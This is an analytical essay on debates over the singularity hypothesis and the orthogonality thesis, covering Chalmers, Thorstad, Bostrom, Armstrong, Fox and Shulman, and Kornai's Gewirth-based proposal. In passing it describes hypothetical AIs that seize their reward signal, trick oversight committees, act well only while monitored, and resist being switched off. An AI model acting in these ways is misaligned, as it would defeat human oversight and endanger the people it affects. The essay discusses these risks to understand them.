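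The symposium therefore gave the claim less expert scrutiny than the number of commentaries suggests, but it did show that philosophers were willing to discuss the subject in print. Two commentators objected even to that, McDermott because he thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important, and Dennett because he thought the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

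### The sceptics' objections

Chalmers judged that, of the seven wholly sceptical authors, only Bringsjord, McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with the premises in detail. He was judging his own critics, but he said which premise each objection would have to refute.

Susan Greenfield, a neuroscientist, argued that there is more to intelligence than processing information, and that a machine might lack understanding. Chalmers replied that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information processing. If intelligence is understanding, the same argument applies to understanding. People could create a machine that understands as well as we do, then one that understands better, and that machine could create others that understand better still. This reply answers the objection that Chalmers was discussing the wrong ability, but it will not persuade someone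 who doubts that engineers could reproduce understanding at all. Greenfield may be such a doubter, since Awret reads her as denying both that the brain is a machine and that we will be able to emulate it.

Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers answered with a timetable that he admitted was rough. He allowed one century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. The total would still fall within the centuries that his premise allows.

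Bringsjord's objection came from the theory of computation. No ordinary computer, however fast, can solve certain well-defined problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Theorists can describe imaginary machines that solve such problems, and these belong to a higher class than ordinary computers. Bringsjord argued that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so a series of improvements that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also held that human minds are already in the higher class, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

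Chalmers replied that a mind's computational class does not settle how intelligent it is. If human minds are in the lower class, that class includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. If they are in the higher class, nature must contain physical processes that go beyond ordinary computation, and engineers could use them too. Either way, AI++ remains possible. This seems to me his most decisive answer, because it does not depend on how fast anything improves.

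Prinz invoked Bostrom's simulation argument, on which a civilisation capable of building superintelligence would probably run many simulated worlds. If a singularity is likely, Prinz suggested, it has probably happened already, and we are living in one of those simulations. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before our own machines became a threat to them. Chalmers thought that most simulations would run unwatched, as when scientists today leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. Unobserved simulated beings would pose little danger to their creators, who would have little reason to destroy them. Prinz also thought we might destroy ourselves by ordinary means, such as weapons or disease. Chalmers left that open, since he was claiming only what will happen absent defeaters, and a catastrophe is a defeater.

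Dennett's one concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would still be enormously significant.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy keep adding to what people can do, so no special argument is needed to show that ordinary progress would eventually produce superintelligence. Chalmers thought Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He granted that economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but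 said Hanson gave no argument that it could do in centuries what had previously taken 100,000 years. The two were partly talking about different things, since Hanson, as Awret explains, thought that what matters is the collective ability of a civilisation, not the intelligence of any individual system.

### The neglected thesis

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander may have come closest. In Awret's summary, he argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. Chalmers's reply concentrates on other parts of Aleksander's case, such as his claim that designing a machine cleverer than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds.

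Chalmers came across one of the most interesting responses outside the symposium, at a discussion in Berkeley, where a teacher in the audience pointed out that Good's reasoning about machines seems to apply to teaching. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching. Those teachers could train better ones again, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

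Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so something must be wrong with the parody. Chalmers suggested that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that proportionality may fail for teaching, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can say that machines differ from pupils in these respects, but that claim is not part of Good's reasoning.

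### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Another philosopher, Thorstad (2024), later provided the detailed examination that Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

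One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

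Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Growth may also run into physical limits, such as how much energy a circuit can take without overheating.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

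Thorstad then argues that the Turing example cannot show that growth would last through many rounds of improvement, because it is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that using the example this way confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. He also sees no reason to call the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person small, since Turing's achievements suggest it was large.

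These points leave Chalmers with very little evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they do not show that it is false. Thorstad seems to have become more careful about this. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and "undersupported" in the published abstract.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than Chalmers's premise. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he considers such exponential growth often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But Chalmers's "soon after" means within decades, so growth at that rate would satisfy the amplification premise if a thousandfold increase is enough for superintelligence.

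*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a colleague, answers recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Davidson and his colleague argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. They also offer empirical evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible.

The findings from Anthropic also bear on Thorstad's bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they observed no strong diminishing returns. This counts against the idea that the easy improvements had run out by 2026, but one company's progress over a year or so cannot show whether the gains would last through the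 many generations of machines that Chalmers's argument requires.

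## The orthogonality thesis: Bostrom's statement and Armstrong's defence

In the first half of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that nobody should count on machines becoming kinder as they become more intelligent, a claim he named the orthogonality thesis. If they did become kinder, an intelligence explosion would be welcome. The paper's second half is about instrumental convergence. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, published a longer defence of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* (2013).

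### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom starts from Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds, with humanity in one small corner. He says that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, despite their seemingly very different personalities. He adds that an AI could be stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury or offspring, but a machine need not care about these.

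The thesis is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Much of the thesis's plausibility comes from this definition, because the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, just as a satnav finds a route the same way for an ambulance or a getaway car.

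In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the academic John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, imagined a person whose great ambition is to count every blade of grass on Earth. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational, but economists generally do not, as long as the person's preferences are consistent. Danaher thought Bostrom's concept of intelligence was closer to the economists' concept of rationality, except that it also includes great skill at getting what one wants.

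Bostrom says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex goals, or the processing power to connect them properly to its decisions, which may be necessary for having goals at all. A machine that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility. Bostrom allows that even people who knew how to make a machine superintelligent might find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing, such as respecting human beings.

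Bostrom called these exceptions "weak constraints" in 2012, but in his 2014 book he wrote only of "some qualifications". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post comparing the two passages, objects that the exceptions rule out so many combinations of intelligence and goals that they defeat the thesis. They do defeat a thesis about every possible combination, but the argument for AI risk concerns very intelligent machines, and a shortage of memory is a problem for unintelligent ones. Danaher had asked a harder question in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). If some goals are too complex for a simple mind, might others be too trivial or inconsistent for a very intelligent one?

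### Hume and three ways to do without him

The objection that most concerned Bostrom is that intelligence might lead to moral knowledge, which might lead to good behaviour. Danaher set out the argument in steps. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them. Those beliefs forbid some goals, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could not have those goals.

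The Humean theory of motivation is incompatible with the middle step, because it implies that a machine could know that killing people is wrong and still have no desire to avoid it, just as someone can know the rules of chess and have no wish to play.

Many philosophers reject the Humean theory, so Bostrom gave three ways his thesis could be true without it. One is that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. The pi calculator might be somewhat motivated by the belief that it should not destroy cities to make room for computers, but its desire for more digits would always be stronger. Danaher doubted this because he thought a moral belief that motivates at all would provide a decisive reason to act. But people often do things they believe to be wrong, which counts against his view.

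A machine might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. The pi calculator needs accurate beliefs about circuits and electricity. It also needs to know that people object to dying, to predict what they will do, but it does not obviously need to know whether their deaths would be bad. Danaher was sceptical in 2012, since planning seems to require accurate beliefs about the world. By 2014 he found the point harder to rebut, and compared it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards whatever helps genes survive, which could include false beliefs.

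Finally, Bostrom suggests that a system could be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs or desires. He says the thesis would still hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given goal. Danaher replied that this does little more than restate the thesis, and he was right. A mind without beliefs escapes an objection about beliefs, but that does not show that it could have any given goal.

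Danaher also noticed that Bostrom offers no formal argument for the thesis and mainly defends it against objections. Bostrom's case is therefore strongest against people who think that intelligence guarantees good goals, and weaker as a positive account of how intelligence and goals are related.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Some philosophers think that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, however well a person acts on them. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else. But when planning ahead, he will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

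Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could plan very well for his strange purpose, comparing surgeons, checking their records, and finding the cheapest one who operates without anaesthetic on Tuesdays.

Danaher called this reply "a dubious definitional game". He suspected that Parfit's example works, if it does, because someone very good at planning could not remain indifferent to future Tuesdays. He may be right, but it is hard to see which planning skill would remove the indifference. On Monday, the man can foresee that he will be screaming on Tuesday and will regret his choice, and still not care. If he expects to cancel the operation when he wakes up, being good at planning would lead him to make cancelling impossible. Danaher said that he had no idea whether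 anyone could create a superintelligence with this preference.

Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. Bostrom focuses on planning because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be dangerous even if philosophers would not call it rational. However, a machine able to take over the world may need more than the instrumental reasoning covered by this definition. Müller and Cannon (2021) base a charge of equivocation on this point in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

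### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong admits that some readers may think the thesis too obvious to need defending. For a moral anti-realist, a superintelligence has no independent moral facts to discover that could show its goals are mistaken, so there is no reason to expect it to give up making paperclips and become kind. But some people who deny independent moral facts will disagree. Danaher had defended a constructivist view, on which moral facts are built out of practical rationality, and a constructivist could think that any good enough reasoner is committed to them.

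Armstrong wrote the paper partly because the opposite view was surprisingly common. He mentions the computer scientist András Kornai, who relied on Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others, and he cites Danaher's 2012 blog post in a footnote as an example of online criticism. He asks what goals people could program into an AI and leaves the dispute about moral realism open, since no experiment can currently resolve it. To avoid misleading associations, he uses "intelligent" to mean "efficient", or good at achieving goals in varied situations.

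He then says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Some goals are also too complicated for any agent to use. An agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking what the goal was took twenty years.

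Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The thesis is about which agents could exist, not about how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. These restrictions barely weaken the argument for AI risk, because the goals that worry people, such as making paperclips, are simple and do not refer to the agent's intelligence.

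### The argument from ideal agents

Armstrong's first example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter, one of the commentators on Chalmers. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. In a simplified form, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

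Σ *w*(*h*) × *R*(*a*, *h*)

where *w*(*h*) is the weight it gives to hypothesis *h*, and *R*(*a*, *h*) is the total reward that the action would bring if *h* were true. To make AIXI pursue paperclips instead of digits of pi, its designer would change *R* and leave the rest alone. The formula has no term for moral truth, and by Armstrong's account no other agent does better at collecting reward, apart from a finite constant.

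No computer could run AIXI, and even the computable approximations need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong uses a thought experiment to extend the argument to the real world. He supposes that an agent as powerful as AIXI, which could not itself exist, has the task of designing an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. The agent would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective one possible.

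Anyone who denies the thesis, he argues, must therefore believe that for some goal G all of the following are true:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. Such a society could not achieve G by its own efforts either.
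5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims" and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. People have organised themselves to do very strange things, and a truthful threat of destruction would make them try hard at almost anything.

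The list is weaker than its length suggests. Armstrong says the later claims all derive from the first, so someone who has a reason to believe the first can accept the others too. A person who thinks that every capable reasoner must come to respect others will expect the unlimited designer to fail, just as it would fail to design a four-sided triangle. But the list shows that this person has to explain why the obstacle would arise when real machines, with limited time and memory, try to pursue a goal well. The obstacle cannot lie in the idea of doing so, because AIXI is a coherent piece of mathematics.

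AIXI is also an awkward example because it maximises its reward signal rather than whatever the signal is supposed to measure. Such an agent might find it easier to seize control of the signal than to make paperclips, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI might rewire its programmers' brains to satisfy them. This makes AIXI no safer, but it weakens the claim that any measurable goal can be its final goal. One reader of an online draft of *General purpose intelligence* was nervous more generally because Armstrong sometimes drew bold philosophical conclusions from speculative mathematics.

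### Machines that people could build

An agent may be possible even if nobody could build it, so Armstrong next considers which goals people could give a human-level AI. If engineers built an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, they could replace that function with any other. Many designs, such as neural networks, have no separate function to replace. For these he points to the range of human motives, listing saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists, "instinctive accountants" and conceptual artists. He argues that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal that a person has ever had, for example by copying that person's brain.

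Armstrong extends the range of goals an intelligent agent could pursue by noting that someone with a gun to their head will do nearly anything, and is no less intelligent for it. Similarly, one part of an AI could threaten to erase the rest unless it makes progress towards a goal such as filling in forms. Armstrong compares this to a job, since people do many things for money that they would never do for their own sake. A critic could say that the threatened part's only final goal is still survival. This matters to a philosopher classifying final goals, but very little to anyone the AI might harm in order to fill in forms.

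Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent machines, because the process that created them might limit their goals. He describes two ways it could be wrong. Under what he calls Incompleteness, many kinds of goal would be impossible for any superintelligence that people designed. Under Convergence, every such machine would end up with one of a few goals. He finds Convergence very unlikely, because designers would do everything they could to prevent it if they suspected it, and their efforts would have to fail nearly every time. He admits that the same argument is weaker against Incompleteness.

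Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that served G best. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to hold that an Oracle is impossible, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. An opponent could reply that a real superintelligence might refuse to answer if it saw what the questions were for. That reply assumes that anything able to make such predictions also has goals of its own, which is a large part of what Armstrong disputes.

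Armstrong also suggests that a committee of human-level AIs could check everything a superintelligence does, but concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence were clever enough to trick any committee. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Suppose 999 of a thousand possible designs for a superintelligence would be disastrous. Disaster would be almost certain if engineers chose at random, but there would be almost no danger if they could recognise the safe design and wanted to build it. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one we are in.

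Bostrom accepts that if designers can reliably give a superintelligence the goal they intend, we can predict its behaviour from what they want. Armstrong says more explicitly that the first AIs will come from a particular team with particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow part of the space of goals. He writes that the thesis's relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to instil them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about AI safety, also limits the thesis to a claim about which AIs are possible, not which ones a researcher would want to build.

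Others have read much more into the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely, or even nearly certain. The author blames the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The author also blames Armstrong's statement that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which a reader could easily take to mean that every goal is about equally likely. In a small poll, 14 of 16 people chose the option that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The author admits that some of them may have meant only that neither strictly implies the other, and in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 chose options about possibility.

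The post also points out that Bostrom makes a claim about likelihood. He writes that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This engineering claim does not follow from the thesis. It is plausible if programmers write goals by hand, since pi is easier to define than welfare, but much less obvious for systems that learn from human examples.

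Later critics have raised the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety will depend on the specific goals that future systems develop. Human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain those goals, so the thesis could be true but irrelevant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls it highly unrealistic to separate intelligence absolutely from values, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this is true of the minds that evolution produces, it does not show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible.

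The thesis still matters to anyone who would otherwise rely on intelligence to make a machine good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it modestly, as a reason not to be extremely confident, before deploying a capable agent, that it will be harmless. Danaher reached a similar position even though he was inclined to believe a version of the objection from moral knowledge. Because he was not certain of it and the stakes were high, he thought we should proceed for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

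### Two papers from one institute

Bostrom and Armstrong both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Each thanks the other in his acknowledgements, and the institute funded Armstrong's paper, so that paper is not independent support for Bostrom's.

Bostrom's paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, an established refereed journal on philosophy and AI. Armstrong's appeared in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, an annual that its publisher, Addleton Academic Publishers, describes as international and peer-reviewed. In *How a widely used ranking system ended up with three fake journals* (2024), the Jagiellonian University philosophers Tomasz Żuradzki and Leszek Wroński reported that *Analysis and Metaphysics* ranked sixth among 806 philosophy journals in one citation ranking because Addleton's journals cited one another heavily. They found that these journals were full of automatically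 generated papers and that three of them shared an editorial board that included ten dead people.

Their evidence comes from recent issues and does not show how the journal treated submissions in 2013. A reader who looked through the contents of one of its sister journals thought the sister journal had been fairly normal until about 2020. Still, the journal's publication of Armstrong's paper is weaker evidence of academic acceptance than publication in *Minds and Machines* would have been. Many of his readers probably found the paper online, since he posted the full text on the forum LessWrong before the journal printed it. Danaher, whose criticism had helped prompt the paper, wrote in July 2014 that he had not read it.

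## Kantian and moral realist objections to orthogonality

Bostrom and Armstrong kept moral philosophy out of the orthogonality thesis as far as they could by defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals. But many philosophers think reason does more than find means to ends. Chalmers had raised that possibility in 2010, two years before Bostrom's paper.

### Hume, Kant and the intelligence explosion

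Much of Chalmers's writing on machine values is about how to give the first AIs good values, in the hope that each generation will pass them on. He admitted that he had largely assumed Hume's view that intelligence and values are independent, so a system can be as intelligent and rational as we like and still value anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discard the values its makers gave it because it finds them irrational.

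Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers thought that if this were true, it would be harder to control the values of later machines, but those values might be better. An intelligence explosion might then bring a "morality explosion" and leave us with benign machines.

Chalmers gave several ways in which this inference could fail. An intelligent agent may not be rational, as seems true of a brilliant mathematician who gambles away every salary. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality, which a very intelligent machine could lack. Greater intelligence might also change values without improving them, for example by making all minds more curious but no kinder. And Kant may have been wrong. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain.

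Chalmers was also wary of the Humean picture, in which a system's goals are separate from its reasoning about facts and means. Engineers can certainly build at least a limited system this way, and discussions of AI tend to assume this design. But he thought it was not obvious that every AI would have it, that human minds have it, or that it is an effective route to AI. These doubts concern which machines people are likely to build rather than which are possible.

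The contributors to the 2012 symposium hardly discussed the question. Awret found Kantian elements in two of the 26 commentaries, neither by a philosopher. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, described self-improving programs that can rewrite their own values. Awret counted these programs as Kantian because they connect values with rationality, even if they decide to eliminate humanity. The physicist Frank Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, held that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would stop AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. According to Awret, Tipler's reason was that good science requires honesty. Good science does require honesty, but someone can use honest data to make a poison and still lie to the victim.

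In his reply, Chalmers discussed Tipler's physics but not his ethics, and did not return to Hume and Kant. None of the nine philosophers in the symposium focused on the question, although it was the part of Chalmers's article closest to traditional moral philosophy.

### The argument from moral facts

The realist objection to orthogonality does not need Kant. It adds moral realism to the argument from moral knowledge that Bostrom had tried to answer, and it has three premises:

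1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would come to know them.
3. Anyone who knows a moral fact is motivated to act on it.

So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits a version of this argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström and notes that its premises are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view behind the third premise. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

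Anti-realists deny the first premise. Bostrom denies the second when he suggests that a machine could plan superbly without acquiring moral knowledge. In a 2014 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher thought there was a strong case that superintelligent machines would seek the truth, because people would guide their early development and would presumably want them to have accurate beliefs. This does not settle the matter, because an engineer might test a machine's beliefs about bridges and proteins but never its beliefs about right and wrong.

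The third premise, the one Humeans deny, was the main target of the fullest early reply, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, which Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman presented at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in 2010. They considered three ways in which intelligence might make a machine kinder. Kindness might be to the machine's advantage, the machine might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argued that each is insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

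The blogger Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported a talk in which Fox explained why a superintelligence might not benefit from being kind. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because customers count it will stop doing so when they no longer count it. Such agents behave well because others can monitor, punish and reward them, and people may be unable to do any of that to a superintelligence.

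Fox and Shulman's general model of an intelligent agent was AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Armstrong also used. As Müller and Cannon explain, such an agent can learn about its surroundings, but it receives its reward function from outside and cannot revise it. It could learn every moral fact there is and go on pursuing the same reward. This one counterexample is enough to support the paper's title, "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence". The example is less useful for predicting what real machines will do, because they might be able to revise their goals, and we cannot infer how they would use that ability from a model that lacks it.

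Dung rejects the argument even on the strongest form of internalism, which says that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on why lying is wrong, give students wise advice, and lie without a qualm. A strong internalist can accept that this person could exist, and would usually say that the professor does not really judge lying to be wrong, but only uses the words or lacks the concept. A superintelligence could likewise tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. The internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely made the judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

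This puts the second and third premises in conflict. If knowing that killing is wrong includes caring about it, the third premise is secure, but the second is in doubt because great intelligence may give a machine only the professor's kind of understanding. If knowledge does not include caring, the second premise is plausible, but the professor is a counterexample to the third. Many internalists in any case claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine need not be either.

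Even if all three premises are true, morality might not protect us, because the machine's moral motives might be weaker than its other motives, as Bostrom had suggested. Danaher noted that the argument removes the danger only if the moral truth favours human survival. Müller and Cannon think that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though it might not need to harm anyone to bring extinction about.

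### Kornai's proposal

Most people who raised the Kantian objection did so in a paragraph or a blog comment. The computer scientist András Kornai turned it into a research programme in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. He claimed that the programme could guarantee that advanced AI would pose no existential threat.

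Kornai argued that no physical safeguard could give this guarantee and that only a mathematical proof would do. There have been five great mass extinctions in the past half-billion years, or about one every hundred million years, and he required that a machine able to end the world be no more dangerous than that. He calculated that it could then make at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits. His figure assumes 10⁵⁶ operations a year, but one operation per Planck time, the limit he appeals to, gives only about 10⁵¹. The tolerance should therefore be nearer one in 10⁵⁹, which is still far too strict for a physical device.

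Kornai wanted a moral principle that would bind machines in the way a mathematical proof does. Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent they are, so we can be sure that a superintelligence will not do it, whatever its goals. Kornai thought that the American philosopher Alan Gewirth had proved such a principle in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

Gewirth starts from an agent that acts for purposes and can reason, and assumes nothing about its morals. In Kornai's summary, which keeps the numbering of a longer version, the agent has to accept these steps in turn:

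- (1) I do X voluntarily for some purpose E.
- (2) E is good, by my own definition of "good".
- (3) My freedom and well-being are necessary conditions of my acting at all.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
- (5) I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being, though perhaps nobody else has.
- (9) Other agents have a claim right to theirs.
- (13) Every agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being.

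A claim right is a right that puts a duty on other people. Gewirth derives a version of the Golden Rule from the last step, that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect as well as their own. He thinks anyone who acts for a purpose and rejects this rule contradicts themselves.

Philosophers disagreed sharply about whether Gewirth's argument works. Kornai quotes Edward Regis, who praised its "enormous deductive rigor", and Kai Nielsen, who wrote that its central thesis "just has to be wrong". E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth reduced evil to an error in logic. Kornai welcomed that result, because if wickedness is a kind of incompetence, the more competent machines should restrain the less competent ones.

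Kornai wanted to replace the dispute with a formal proof that a computer could check. If Gewirth's argument survived this, he wrote, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for every AI able to understand it. He did not formalise the argument himself, and his worked example is a remark of Thomas Aquinas that even God cannot make a mountain without making a valley. Gewirth's version of his argument takes 380 pages, and Kornai thought logicians would have to extend their existing systems to handle the intentions, rights and purposes it deals with. He expected the difficulties to be not vastly different from those that AI researchers already face in planning and reasoning. That seems optimistic, since he reports elsewhere in the article that fifteen people, many of them part-time, took six years to formalise a 255-page proof in algebra. The length of Gewirth's argument also fits poorly with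 Kornai's demand that a safety guarantee should not depend on highly complex arguments.

### Gewirth's steps and the paperclip maximiser

A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips buys wire to make them, so it accepts step (1). Paperclips are "good" in Gewirth's minimal sense that the machine aims at them, so it accepts (2). It cannot make them if someone switches it off or locks it up, so it accepts (3) and, in a sense, (4). Up to this point, Gewirth's argument agrees with the instrumental convergence thesis. Kornai notices this and says that Gewirth's claim is stronger than Bostrom's or Omohundro's, since it makes freedom and well-being necessary for any action at all.

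The machine can stop at step (5). Gewirth argues that I cannot consistently say that I must have my freedom and also that others may take it away. But "must" can express a need without implying that others have a duty to meet it. A chess player must keep the king in order to go on playing, but does not think that the opponent has a duty to spare it. The paperclip maximiser can likewise say that it needs its freedom and will fight anyone who tries to take it, without saying that they would be doing wrong. Since it claims no right for itself, consistency does not require it to grant one to other agents. Kornai reports that Gewirth defended the step with particular care against people who deny that there are any rights, and the paperclip maximiser is such a sceptic.

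A machine that did accept (5) would find it harder to avoid (9). It might claim that it has rights because it makes paperclips, and that agents who make none have no such rights. Gewirth can answer that the machine needs freedom for any purpose, so its claim rests on the fact that it acts for purposes, as other agents do.

Kornai expected any trouble in applying the argument to machines to arise at its start. A loose coalition of AIs might deny that there is a single "I" to address, and a superintelligence might have good reasons to reject our ordinary ideas about time, action and purpose. Both are possible, but a paperclip maximiser could accept all our ordinary ideas and still stop at (5).

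Kornai conceded that even if the proof were flawless, a machine might not recognise humans as agents. People poison termites without a thought but treat their pets much better, and throughout history they have denied their enemies' rights by calling them subhuman. An AI might do the same to humans. Kornai suggested building this recognition deeply into machines, or proving that a rational agent ought to equip itself with it. He also suggested that humanity should behave better, since he saw little reason for a higher intelligence to look kindly on a species that lets its own members starve.

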